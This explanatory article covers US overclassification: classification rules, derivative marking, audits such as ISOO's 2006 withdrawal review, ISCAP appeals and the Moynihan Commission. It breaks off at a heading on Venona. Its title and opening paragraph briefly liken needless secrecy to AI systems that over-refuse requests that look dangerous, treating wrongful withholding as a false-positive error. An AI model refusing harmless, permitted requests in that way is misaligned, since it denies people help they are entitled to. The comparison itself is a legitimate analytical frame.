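# Overclassification: how much there is, what it costs science and security, and what it predicts for AI refusal

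## What is overclassification, and how does information become secret?

Overclassification means classifying government information that does not meet the legal standard for secrecy, or keeping information classified at too high a level or for too long. Officials classify information by deciding that its release would harm national security, marking it accordingly, and limiting it to people with a security clearance. Most of the evidence about how often they overclassify comes from the United States, which has a large formal system that commissions, inspectors and historians have long criticized for it. Unneeded secrecy prevents voters and legislators from seeing what the government is doing, and officials in one agency may miss what officials in another already know, but too little secrecy can get people killed. Anyone who controls information that might do harm faces some version of this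 problem, now including companies whose AI systems refuse requests that look dangerous.

In the United States the classification rules come almost entirely from the President. The current set is Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed on December 29, 2009 (White House, *21st Century Government*). It replaced a 1995 order and the 2003 amendments to it. In June 2022 National Security Council staff told agencies that they aimed to overhaul the system. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) is the unit of the National Archives that oversees classification across the executive branch. According to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), talks about the overhaul continued through 2024 without producing new policies, and 13526 was still the governing order in August 2025. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's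 Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) still pointed readers to the same order, and no replacement seems to have followed by early December 2026.

Nuclear information is the main exception to presidential control. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about making atomic weapons, or about producing special nuclear material and using it for energy, is Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists without anyone deciding that it should be. The usual phrase is "born classified," as the Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* explains. (The commission was a bipartisan panel on government secrecy that reported in 1997.)

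### The levels and the legal test

Everything else becomes secret only when an official decides it should. The official picks one of three levels, based on the harm to national security that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Confidential means damage, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage.

The order defines damage as harm to the national defense or foreign relations, but it has no scale for telling "serious" from "exceptionally grave." The Moynihan Commission noted that many classifiers have long criticized these standards as vague. Reasonable people can disagree about where a given fact belongs. When the commission reported, 71 percent of classified information was at the middle level, Secret, with 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret.

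An official may classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must hold original classification authority, which is written authority to make information secret in the first place. The government must own, produce or control the information, and the information must fall into an eligible category. Finally, the official must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage.

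There are eight categories:

- military plans, weapons systems and operations
- information from foreign governments
- intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology
- foreign relations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- programs for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities
- the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations and the like
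- weapons of mass destruction

These categories cover much of what a government does, so the damage requirement has to be the main limit on what gets classified. That requirement is less strict than it sounds. The official must be able to describe the damage, but the marking on the document needs only a concise reason that cites a category. The order also presumes that disclosing information a foreign government supplied in confidence would cause damage.

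The test also leaves out the benefits of disclosure. Agencies may weigh the public interest when they consider declassifying, but only in exceptional cases and at a senior official's discretion. The Moynihan Commission blamed much overclassification on this kind of imbalance, in which classifiers thought about the benefits of classifying without giving equal weight to the drawbacks.

Under the order, officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. If the doubt is about the level, they must use the lower one. Nobody can enforce the first rule in court, because by its own terms it creates no rights subject to judicial review. The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no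 protection.

### From one decision to hundreds of documents

In a hypothetical example, Navy engineers testing a new ship's radar called Lantern find that it loses track of small drones beyond 31 kilometers. In March 2026 the official in charge of the program, who holds classification authority at the Secret level, considers the figure. It fits the category for vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. She can also describe the damage disclosure could do, since an enemy who knew the figure could gather drones just beyond that range. She decides that the damage would be serious and marks the figure Secret.

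That is original classification, the first decision that a piece of information is secret. She also has to set an end date, based on how long the figure will stay sensitive. If she cannot settle on an earlier date or event, the default is 10 years, but she may choose up to 25 if she determines that the figure's sensitivity requires it. She chooses 25, so the classification is set to end in March 2051.

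Few people have original classification authority, the power to classify information in the first place. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 officials with this authority, and the Information Security Oversight Office believes many of them do not need it. At one agency its staff inspected, four people held the authority and none had used it in nearly 15 years.

Her decision then goes into a classification guide, a written list of which information in a program is secret, at what level and for how long. Lantern's guide now lists detection range against small drones as Secret until March 2051. People who use the guide look up that entry instead of working out the damage again.

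An engineer puts the figure in a test report. A budget analyst copies it from the report into a funding request, a trainer puts it on a slide, and a contractor quotes it in a classified email to which a dozen people reply. Each of them marks the new document Secret and carries the date forward, and within a few years the decision to classify that one figure has produced hundreds of secret documents. Marking a new document secret because it repeats or restates classified information, or because a guide says to, is called derivative classification. People with a security clearance can generally do it without original authority. If a document draws on several sources, its author must use the longest period of secrecy among them, so if the trainer's slide also includes a fact that is secret until 2055, the slide takes the 2055 date.

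Derivative decisions also far outnumber original ones in the real system. ISOO counted 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in fiscal year 2017, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, or about 840 derivative decisions for every original one. ISOO stopped reporting government-wide figures after that year because the agencies' data was so poor and inconsistent, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

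The first decision matters a great deal because derivative classifiers must respect it. If Lantern's manufacturer had already printed the range in a sales brochure, the official's decision to classify it would have been a mistake, and every later author who used the number would repeat that mistake until someone corrected the guide. The order encourages and expects cleared readers to challenge such mistakes, and promises that they won't face retribution. The Information Security Oversight Office notes that agencies must also review their guidance at least every five years.

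The guides are often flawed. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) examined nine of them in fiscal year 2024, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found fault with eight. Two did not give a classification level for every item. Three lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency with a compliant guide, none of the employees interviewed knew it existed. ISOO also checked 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. That error rate is weak evidence of overclassification because the sample is small and the most common fault was a missing list of sources, though some documents did have the wrong duration.

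### How the secret ends

The classification of the Lantern figure lapses automatically in March 2051 unless an official has extended it. As a backstop, records of permanent historical value lose their classification at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

The Navy could get around both. An official with the right authority can extend the period. The 25-year limit runs from the date of each document, not from the first decision, so a Lantern report written in 2040 could stay secret until 2065. Agency heads can also seek exemptions from automatic declassification on nine grounds. Two might apply to an old radar still in service, because they cover information whose release would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a weapon system or reveal current vulnerabilities. Exempt records generally open at 50 years, but agencies can propose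 to keep specific information secret for 75 years or longer.

A historian who does not want to wait can ask the agency to review a particular document. If the agency refuses, and refuses again on internal appeal, the historian can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), the highest body for such appeals, made up of senior officials from the main national security departments and the National Archives. An agency head who loses there can still appeal to the President. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that on March 16, 2026, the panel released parts of a document from the Lyndon B. Johnson Presidential Library and kept other parts classified. The document, which had never been classified above Confidential, the lowest level, was about sites the government had surveyed for Project Greek Island, the Cold War bunker for Congress.

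### Four kinds of overclassification

The order includes rules on training staff to avoid "over-classification" and on receiving complaints about it. It doesn't define the term, although it defines 47 others, but its limits on secrecy imply four ways of exceeding them.

The plainest kind of overclassification is secrecy that nobody needs, as with a radar range that anyone can read in a brochure. Information can also be classified at too high a level. If the Lantern official had marked the figure Top Secret when the likely damage from disclosure was only serious, sailors with Secret clearances could not have read the manual for their own radar. Information can also stay classified for too long. For example, the Navy might scrap Lantern in 2038 but leave the figure secret until 2051.

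The last is too narrow a compartment. To see classified information, a person must be cleared for its level and need it for their job. A compartment is an extra restriction that keeps information even from people cleared for its level. The order permits these restrictions, called special access programs, when a statute requires one or when a senior official finds that the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules are not enough. Officials must keep the number to "an absolute minimum." If the Navy put the Lantern figure in a compartment without good reason, an Army officer with a Secret clearance might never learn about the blind spot, even if the officer's base relied on the same radar.

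Needless or overlong secrecy mostly keeps information from the public, while levels that are too high and compartments that are too narrow mostly keep it from other officials. Officials may wrongly withhold a document from colleagues even when it should be secret from the public. Any estimate of how much the government overclassifies depends on which of these problems the estimator counts.

### Two errors

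All four are cases of wrongful withholding, which means keeping back information that officials should have released, whether to the public or to a colleague. In testing terms, this is a false positive. The opposite error, a false negative, is wrongful release, which means releasing information that officials should have kept back. Any system for withholding information will produce both errors, because the people who run it have to decide before they know what disclosure would do. If they require less evidence of damage before classifying, fewer dangerous facts get out but more harmless ones stay secret. Requiring more evidence has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors at once takes better judgment about which facts are harmful.

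The rule on significant doubt favors release, but several of the order's procedures favor secrecy. An employee without classification authority who believes that information should be classified must protect it while the responsible agency takes up to 30 days to decide. When an agency head appeals an ISCAP decision to the President, the information stays classified in the meantime. Each provision is sensible on its own, since officials can release a secret later but cannot easily take one back. Together, they usually keep information secret while its classification is in dispute.

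The tradeoff may not always be so strict. The Moynihan Commission found that many people inside the government thought the system both classified too much and failed to protect the nation's core secrets. That is a perception, not a measurement, but it is plausible because money and attention for security are limited, and people who see harmless papers stamped Secret every day may stop taking the stamp seriously. The commission quoted Justice Potter Stewart's remark that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified." If he was right, a government that classified less might also lose fewer of the secrets that matter.

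## How much is overclassified, and how can anyone tell?

Nobody knows what share of the United States' classified information ought to be open. Estimates from people who have worked inside the system range from 1 percent to 90 percent. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from different definitions of overclassification. Some people included only documents that break the classification rules, while others included anything not worth keeping secret, even if an official could lawfully classify it. A few audits have checked documents directly. Their numbers are more trustworthy than the estimates, but each audit covers a small and unusual part of the system.

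### What insiders have guessed

The lowest estimates came from ISOO, the classification oversight office. The Moynihan Commission reported in 1997 that for over a decade the office had put the share of needlessly classified documents between 1 and 10 percent. ISOO's director, Steven Garfinkel, told a congressional hearing in 1982 that about 5 percent of the documents his staff reviewed clearly didn't merit classification. In 1992 the office reported on a review of nearly 11,000 documents, concluding that 1.5 percent should not have been classified and another 1.7 percent were questionable. Four years later Garfinkel told the commission's staff that the figure was between 5 and 10 percent "at most," so he apparently thought the problem was somewhat bigger than the review's results indicated.

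A 1995 white paper from the Pentagon's inspector general was also reassuring, calling the department's classification process "fundamentally sound" and denying that needless secrecy explained the size of its classified holdings.

The highest estimates of overclassification are close to 90 percent. In 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees proposed a new classification system under which roughly nine-tenths of the information then classified would no longer qualify. That is an estimate of how much secrecy a stricter rule would remove, not of how often officials broke the existing one. Rodney McDaniel, who had been executive secretary of the National Security Council under Ronald Reagan, estimated that only 10 percent of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets." He had seen a great deal of classified information, but there is no sign that he based his estimate on a count.

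Two more figures come from a hearing on August 24, 2004, whose transcript the House Committee on Government Reform published as *Too Many Secrets* (2005). Christopher Shays, the Connecticut Republican in the chair, asked each witness whether the overclassified share was nearer to 10 percent or to 90. Carol Haave, the deputy under secretary of defense for counterintelligence and security, said she didn't know. Shays told her she knew more than most. She then agreed that overclassification was extensive, and when he pressed her again, she said, "How about if I say 50/50?" That was a notable concession from a Pentagon security official, but it is worth very little as a measurement, since Shays had offered her 10 and 90 and she picked the midpoint.

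J. William Leonard, who had succeeded Garfinkel at ISOO, gave a more careful answer. He said that agencies were increasingly classifying information that the rules did not allow them to classify, but he did not estimate how much. He also said that over 50 percent of information might meet the criteria for classification but still should not be secret, because the government lost more by classifying it than it gained. He drew on his work for ISCAP, the appeals panel, where even the documents that the panel voted to keep secret looked overclassified to him.

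Press coverage immediately blurred that distinction. Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* reported officials as saying that agencies "improperly classify at least half of all documents," but the half Leonard referred to was mostly information that agencies may have classified within the rules.

William Crowell, who represented a Markle Foundation task force on national security but answered for himself, broke the question down by subject and age. He thought officials mostly classified advanced weapons technology correctly at first but then kept it secret too long. For intelligence sources and methods, he guessed that 80 percent of the initial decisions were right, but that nobody declassified the information after the source or method was gone. He thought officials heavily overclassified analysts' conclusions because they feared revealing a source.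 If Crowell was right, a percentage doesn't mean much without a date, because a document that was properly classified can later become needlessly secret.

Thomas Kean, the former New Jersey governor who chaired the 9/11 Commission, is on record with at least three estimates of how much of the classified material he read shouldn't have been classified. The highest is three-quarters, quoted in *Rising Tide of Secrecy*, the 2005 testimony of Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. Blanton traces the quote to a Cox News Service story of July 21, 2004. Within days of that story, Kean told reporters the share was half, according to Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information*. About two decades later, he told a student audience that at least 60 percent of the documents should have been public, as The Tower's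 *9/11 Commission Chair* reports. The figures probably differ because he was describing an impression and never kept a tally. He also read only the documents that bore on one investigation, so even an exact count would not have described the whole system.

These remarks are decent evidence that the problem is large, because Haave and Leonard had good reason to defend the system they helped run and still put the figure at around half. But impressions like these are too imprecise to show whether the true figure is closer to 30 percent or 70 percent.

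### The 2006 audit

The most detailed check of actual documents is the Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006). In December 2005 a researcher, Matthew Aid, complained to the National Archives that historical records had disappeared from its open shelves. The archivist asked for an audit, which grew to cover every such withdrawal since 1995.

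The auditors found ten separate efforts, starting in 1999, to search records that were already public for secrets. These efforts had removed at least 25,315 records from public access. In about 40 percent of cases, the reviewing agency believed that someone had declassified its information without permission. In the other 60 percent, it wanted another agency to review the record.

The auditors examined 1,353 of the withdrawn records. They concluded that 64 percent clearly met the standard for continued classification, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. The results varied enormously from one group of records to another:

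| Who withdrew the records, and from where | Withdrawn | Sampled | Met the standard | Clearly did not | Questionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, various collections | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| Archives staff, Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| CIA, records a researcher had put online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 13% | 9% |
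| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The CIA's withdrawals from the State Department files involved a mix-up over handwritten marks. Reviewers had originally marked the papers with a "D" or an "R," but at different times people took "D" to mean "deny" or "declassified," and "R" to mean "release" or "refer," which meant not to release. As a result, some papers that the State Department and the CIA wanted to release stayed closed, and some that they wanted to withhold went onto the open shelves in 1995. Lawyers at the National Archives noticed the mistake in 1999.

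The CIA then went through the 55 boxes several times, using broader criteria on each pass. It first selected about half of the records it would eventually remove. After reviewing those for classification, it proposed keeping less than 1 percent fully secret and 68 percent partly secret, and releasing the other 32 percent in full. It eventually withheld all of them, along with an equally large group of unclassified records. The CIA acknowledged that it had removed the unclassified records to obscure the sensitive ones. If it had removed only the sensitive records, anyone with an old copy of the file could have identified them.

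The agency produced these false positives on purpose, for a security reason. It had also considered closing all 55 boxes, which would have kept even more from the public. But information has to meet the test for secrecy itself, and the decoys did not. They also misled the archives' staff, who assumed that every withdrawn record was classified. People had requested some of the unclassified records under the Freedom of Information Act, and most of those requests had been pending for up to four years. ISOO was still trying to establish how agencies had handled them.

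ISOO calculated its overall figure of 24 percent by pooling its samples without adjusting for the size of each group. The Air Force withdrawals made up 80 percent of the records in the table but only 30 percent of the sample. Weighting each group by its size lowers the clearly improper share to about 12 percent and raises the questionable share to about 17 percent. The 134 FEMA records also inflate the total. FEMA had properly declassified its information in them in 1994, and the rules in force in 2002 banned agencies from reversing such a decision. The auditors therefore marked all of them as improper, even though some might have met the test for secrecy. Without them, the pooled figure falls from 24 percent to about 15 percent.

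The 64 percent, on the other hand, may overstate how much was properly classified. The auditors passed a record if any of its information clearly met the standard. In the group that a researcher had put online, about 45 percent of the passing records passed only because a CIA official's name appeared on the list of recipients. In many cases someone had written the name in the margin of an otherwise unclassified paper. Nearly all of these withdrawals were due to the same two names, and the CIA had already declassified one of those names elsewhere.

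The Kennedy Library results depended heavily on who was judging. The auditors passed 98 percent of their sample. But when the library sent an early batch of 405 suspect documents to the agencies whose information was in them, the agencies found 319 either unclassified or fit for complete release and wanted only 18 kept entirely secret. The library had withdrawn only about half of that batch, so the two sets of documents don't match exactly, but that can't explain the whole gap. The auditors were probably asking whether the staff had good reason to pull a document, while the agencies were deciding whether they still wanted to protect it.

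ISOO also noticed across the whole audit that agencies often withdrew records because they were able to keep them classified, seldom considering whether they should. Some of the information in those records was already in the State Department's published history of American foreign policy, or in a CIA database that anyone could search at the National Archives.

The audit is also good evidence that records were wrongly released. Most of the sampled records contained information that met the standard for secrecy, and they had been open to anyone who asked. ISOO thought exposure would clearly put national security at greater risk in some cases, while in others the secret was the name of a senior official from the 1950s who was most likely dead.

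None of this gives a rate for the government as a whole, because the auditors sampled records that agencies had already opened once and then singled out as suspicious. Nearly all were more than 25 years old, and information that old has to meet a stricter test to stay secret. The sampling was also rough, since the team reached 27 boxes of State Department files instead of the planned 42 and, when an Air Force box was missing, took the next one on the shelf. But the people who removed these records had the sole task of finding real secrets, and a substantial share of what they removed was harmless.

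### Checks on newer documents

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined more recent material in a June 2006 report on classification errors at the Pentagon. Its staff questioned the classification of 29 of 111 documents, or 26 percent, and found at least one marking error in 92 of the 111. They hadn't chosen the documents at random, so the results apply only to those documents.

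The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general at agencies that classify information to evaluate their agencies' classification practices. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that auditors had found several documents in which staff had marked unclassified information as classified, but no sign of widespread misclassification.

Recent inspections by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) provide less evidence, and their 34 percent error rate for fiscal 2024 combines faulty markings with needless classification. Inspectors look for documents classified at the wrong level, but ISOO gave no separate count of them. Four of the five agencies it inspected mainly read classified information produced by other agencies, and the inspectors had trouble finding documents to review.

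The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) released those figures to the public in September 2025, with *Announcing the Publication of ISOO's Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025), and does not seem to have published a report for fiscal 2025 by early December 2026. The next figures may be even harder to generalize from. Starting in fiscal 2025, ISOO planned to choose which agencies to inspect partly by their security incidents, training records and past inspection results, which is a sensible way to find problems but would make the inspected agencies less typical.

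Reviews like these are good at catching departures from procedure, which may be why they often produce low numbers. Suppose the maker of the Lantern radar really had printed its range in a brochure. Every secret document repeating the figure would be needlessly secret, but an inspector who compared the documents with the classification guide would report an error rate of zero because they all matched it.

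### The appeals panel's record

ISCAP comes closer to asking whether information should still be secret. ISOO reported that the panel decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents in fiscal 2024. The panel released 20 documents in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agency on the other 7, so it overruled the agency at least partly on 79 percent of them. The rate was already high in 2004, when Leonard told the House Committee on Government Reform that the panel reversed agencies, in whole or in part, 60-some percent of the time.

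The panel looks less generous when its releases are measured by length. The documents it released in full came to 140 pages and those it released in part came to 258, so most of the pages it reviewed were in documents that stayed partly secret. One set it released in full, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, had previously been entirely classified.

A high reversal rate shows that agencies often withhold too much in the cases that people appeal. It doesn't generalize to all classified information, because appealed documents aren't a representative sample. Someone outside the government has to know or guess that a document exists, want it enough to ask, and keep going after the agency has refused twice. People that persistent tend to request old documents of historical interest, which are more likely than average to be harmless by now. But agencies release the easiest cases themselves,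 so those never reach the panel. The first effect makes the reversal rate higher than the true rate of overclassification, the second makes it lower, and nobody knows which is stronger.

The panel's members also come mostly from national security departments, so they may consider fewer secrets needless than a historian would. A reversal means only that the information no longer needs protection, so the official who classified the Laos papers in 1961 may have been right to do so.

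The backlog also distorts the results, because the panel decides so few appeals that one year's results depend heavily on which old ones it happens to reach. About 1,200 appeals were pending in fiscal 2024. The panel received 34 new ones that year, decided 14 and closed 44 without a decision because they were ineligible or the appellant had withdrawn them. At that pace the backlog shrinks by 24 appeals a year and would take about 50 years to clear. The Laos appeal has a 2014 case number, which suggests that it waited about a decade.

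Cleared employees, who see far more classified material than outside researchers do, can also appeal to the panel. In fiscal 2024 the panel received one such appeal, from someone at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret.

### Why the totals don't help

ISOO used to publish a yearly count of classification decisions across the government. Blanton compiled the counts from 1980 to 2003. They rose from 8.8 million in 1980 to 15 million in 1985, fell to 3.6 million in 1995 and were back up to 15.2 million in 2003. A war or a new weapons program creates real secrets, so the count can rise without secrecy getting worse, and even a perfect count couldn't show how many of the decisions were mistakes.

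The counts were flawed. The Moynihan Commission explained that agencies sampled their own output at different times and for different lengths of time, then extrapolated. Several agencies admitted that they did little to check the numbers they sent in. One "action" could be a single-page memo or a document hundreds of pages long. Figures from ISOO's data also disagree. Blanton's table shows decisions rising by about a third between 2002 and 2003, while Shays, citing ISOO's report, gave an increase of 8 percent.

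Email probably made this worse. One agency told ISOO in fiscal 2024 that it had created hundreds of classified documents, and the inspectors found that most were replies or forwards. Two agencies could do identical work and report very different totals if one counted every reply and the other counted only the first message. The reported total rose from about 15 million decisions in 2003 to 49 million in fiscal 2017, the last year before ISOO stopped producing government-wide totals. Email and counting habits may explain as much of that rise as any growth in secrecy does.

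Cost figures have the same problem. Agencies told ISOO that they spent $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether the drops in 2022 and 2023 were real or came from changes in accounting.

Total spending on classification isn't a much better measure of overclassification. Government Executive reported that agencies spent about $6.5 billion on classification in fiscal 2003, up from $5.6 billion the year before. That figure excluded the CIA, whose spending was classified. It included guards, secure buildings, clearances and training, most of which the government would need even if it never classified a harmless document, so the cost of overclassification is an unknown fraction of the total.

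### What a sound audit would need

Auditors could usually estimate the overclassified share to within about 3 percentage points from a random sample of 1,000 documents. ISOO's staff reviewed 1,353 documents in under four months in 2006. The difficult parts are choosing the documents at random and deciding what counts as an error.

Random selection normally starts from a complete list, and no such list exists. Leonard told the House Committee on Government Reform that some agencies had no idea how much of their information was classified. Auditors could instead draw documents from classified networks and archives, sampling each agency, level and age group and weighting the results by the size of each group. They would have to include compartments, which few outsiders ever see, and Restricted Data, the nuclear information that falls outside ISOO's authority. They should count distinct facts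 as well as documents, because one mistaken line in a classification guide can cause hundreds of documents to be misclassified. The share of misclassified documents could therefore be much higher or lower than the share of wrong decisions.

The reviewers should not work for the agency whose documents they are judging. At least two of them should read each document without seeing the other's answers, and they should answer several questions separately:

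- Does the document follow its guide or source?
- Does the information meet the legal test for secrecy today, whatever the guide says?
- Are the level, the end date and any compartment right?
- Is keeping the information secret worth what it costs?

Asking separately whether a document's classification breaks the rules and whether the document is worth protecting would show how much of the historical disagreement is real. ISOO's estimate of 1 to 10 percent and Leonard's figure of over 50 percent could both be roughly correct if few classifications break the rules but many of the documents are not worth protecting. It would also help to know how often the two reviewers disagree, because if cleared experts often disagree about the same document, there is little reason to trust any single percentage.

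The audit would need a matching sample of unclassified and declassified papers, to see how many contain information that should have stayed secret. Otherwise, an agency could get a perfect score on overclassification by releasing everything.

Even a careful audit would rest on predictions, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a secret had come out. Past releases offer a partial check. Many of the 25,315 records that agencies withdrew had been on open shelves for years, so investigators could have asked whether the records had harmed anyone. The auditors in 2006 considered only the damage the records could be expected to cause.

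## What did the Moynihan Commission find?

The Moynihan Commission concluded in 1997 that officials classified more than national security required, mostly because few of them considered whether information needed to be secret. The commission traced how ordinary documents become secret and looked for the points where nobody was exercising judgment, but it did not try to measure how much officials overclassified. It asked Congress to put the whole system under a statute, but Congress never did.

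### Members and access

Congress created the commission in 1994 to find ways of classifying less and protecting real secrets better. *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998), a Congressional Research Service report, lists its twelve members. President Clinton chose four, and the four party leaders in the House and Senate chose two each. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, was chairman, and Larry Combest, a Republican who became chairman of the House intelligence committee, was vice chairman. Agencies could not easily dismiss the panel as naive about security, because it also included John Deutch, who was Director of Central Intelligence during much of its work, and Martin Faga, who had run the agency that operates American spy satellites. Other members included Senator Jesse Helms, the White House aide John Podesta and the journalist Ellen Hume. The commission approved its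 16 recommendations unanimously.

The commission held 13 meetings between January 1995 and December 1996, while its staff interviewed officials and visited agencies. The Security Policy Board, an interagency group that wrote security rules, gave the staff access to a process that few outsiders saw. On one visit to the National Security Agency (NSA), the staff read about 100 classified documents. The staff also asked 13 departments and 34 agencies about the sensitive information they protected without classifying it, and 44 of the 47 replied. The commission chose not to examine particular secret operations and mostly left out secrecy in Congress, the courts and the patent system.

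The Moynihan Commission's main conclusion was that the government classified too much. The Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System* describes six earlier inquiries, all of which had reached the same conclusion, starting with the Pentagon's Coolidge Committee in 1956 and ending with the Joint Security Commission in 1994.

### How documents become secret by default

The Moynihan Commission found that officials often skipped the damage test and classified whatever fit an eligible category. With weapons systems, for example, they also classified logistical and administrative details that were unlikely to help an enemy. An official who worked this way would classify the Lantern radar's blind spot, but might also classify the radar's repainting schedule.

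The commission partly blamed Ronald Reagan's 1982 executive order, which said that eligible information "shall be classified." Bill Clinton's 1995 order changed "shall" to "may" and told officials not to classify when they had significant doubt. The commission reported less than two years after that change, so some of what it saw may have been old habit. But the new order let officials justify a decision just by citing a category, so they could still complete the paperwork without considering what damage disclosure might do.

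The commission complained that federal secrets are "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret," as quoted in Government Executive's *Panel* (1997). Between 1990 and 1995, 94 percent of classification actions were derivative, meaning that the person marking the document was not making an original decision. About three million government and industry employees could classify this way. The vast majority had little or no formal training, and many did not know the proper procedures or even realize that they were classifying.

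A real secret should stay secret when someone repeats it, so a high derivative share doesn't by itself show overclassification. The commission was more worried about accountability. Clinton's order required original classifiers to take training, put their names on what they classified and have classification count in their performance ratings. Those classifiers were responsible for 6 percent of classification actions. Most derivative classifiers did not have to sign anything, and the commission argued that people have little reason to think hard about a marking that nobody can trace to them.

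That is plausible, but the commission apparently didn't test it, although it could have. The CIA, the Energy Department and a few other agencies already required all their classifiers to identify themselves, and they told the commission that this caused few administrative problems. The commission did not compare how much these agencies classified before and after the requirement. The CIA and the Pentagon together still accounted for over 80 percent of all classification, although a spy agency would have many secrets with or without this requirement.

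The Moynihan Commission thought classifiers neglected the costs of secrecy, which start as soon as they mark a document. The government then has to guard it, investigate everyone who needs to read it, sometimes prepare a less sensitive version for wider use, and review it again before release. The commission put the cost of protecting classified information at over $5.6 billion in 1995. That covered government and industry but not the CIA, and the industry figure was an estimate from a sample of 23 companies. Secrecy also does harm that is harder to measure in dollars, because it shields bad ideas from people who might have criticized them. The commission thought classifiers should also consider how likely an adversary was to get the information, since it may not be worth protecting if nobody is trying to steal it.

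### The family day memo and other cases

The commission's best-known example is a memo that an intelligence agency sent its employees about a "family day," when relatives could visit. The agency classified the memo Confidential because the person who signed it was under cover. Without the name, it would have been unclassified. Another intelligence agency classified the whole agenda for a meeting with the commission because one word, unimportant to the topic, revealed a classified relationship. When the commission's staff asked at other meetings why certain briefing slides were classified, they got answers such as "I'm not sure."

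The memo and the agenda each contained something secret, so an inspector who checked only for classified information would have found both properly classified. The mistake was to classify the rest of each document when someone could have removed the secret in a few seconds.

At the NSA, nearly every intelligence report the commission's staff read carried a marking that Clinton's order had abolished over a year earlier. The marking, "Originating Agency's Determination Required," set no date for declassification. The NSA knew about the change but had put off updating its software because it expected more changes and wanted to save money by making them all at once.

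Other officials overclassified on purpose. Agencies were using at least 52 markings for information that was sensitive but not classified, and readers in other agencies often didn't know how to handle information marked this way. Some officials admitted to the commission that they classified such information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect it otherwise. They had concluded that breaking the rule was the safest way to protect the information, so more training alone would probably not have changed their minds.

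Officials who classified documents improperly had little chance of being caught. The Information Security Oversight Office conducted no on-site reviews of agencies' classified documents between 1994 and late 1996. The office could report improper classification, but the agencies decided how to respond, and it had sent an agency a formal report on abuse only once.

### What the evidence can support

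This evidence shows that several important agencies were classifying documents thoughtlessly, but not how often they did so. The staff did not choose documents at random, and the commission did not say what share of them were needlessly secret. The family day memo could be typical or the most extreme example they found in two years. The 94 percent figure came from the oversight office's rough yearly counts.

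The commission decided that trying to produce a precise figure for overclassification might be futile and would be unlikely to help explain the causes or find remedies. A fair sample would have been hard to draw, so it was reasonable to doubt that a precise figure was possible. The claim that a figure would be unlikely to help is less convincing, because without a baseline nobody could tell whether the commission's remedies worked. For example, the National Security Council had installed software that stopped its staff from sending an internal email until they certified whether it needed to be classified. The commission's evidence that this reduced classification was the word of one former official, Morton Halperin. A count of classified emails before and after would have been much better.

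### Secrecy as regulation

In his *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan made a broader argument, separate from the commission's findings, that secrecy is a form of government regulation. Unlike most regulations, which control what citizens may do, it controls what they may know. He called it "the ultimate mode" of regulation because people do not even know it is being applied to them.

Moynihan compared secrecy with ordinary regulation, which the United States had found ways to control. The New Deal agencies of the 1930s issued so many rules that Congress and the courts needed a way to keep track of them. The government began publishing the rules in the Federal Register, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gave citizens ways to comment on them and challenge them in court. But the act exempted military and foreign affairs, along with any function that required secrecy in the public interest,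 as the commission's historical appendix, *Secrecy*, explains. A historian who would benefit from a classified document may never learn that it exists, let alone challenge its classification as a factory owner can challenge a safety rule. Moynihan thought Americans, who often complain about overregulation, would complain about secrecy too if they could see it.

Moynihan overstated this a little. Presidents publish their executive orders on classification, so anyone can read the general rules. But outsiders can't see how officials apply them, because the decisions are hidden and many of the classification guides are classified. That supports his main point, since overclassification mostly happens when officials apply the rules.

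Moynihan's best statistic overstates the number of new secrets. In 1995 officials made 21,871 original Top Secret designations and 374,244 derivative ones, and Moynihan asked whether there could really have been 400,000 new secrets whose disclosure would cause "exceptionally grave damage." There weren't, and nobody had claimed there were, because the derivative designations mostly repeated existing secrets. The original designations are a better measure, and about 60 a day still seems like a lot of secrets that could gravely damage the country.

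Moynihan also thought that secrecy distorted the government's judgment, because officials who are used to secrets tend to ignore freely available information. In 1960 the researcher Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. American agencies received the results. The following April the United States backed the Bay of Pigs invasion, which was supposed to set off a popular revolt against Castro but didn't. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if someone had classified it. That is speculation, since the planners might have ignored a secret survey too.

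### Did Truman know about Venona?

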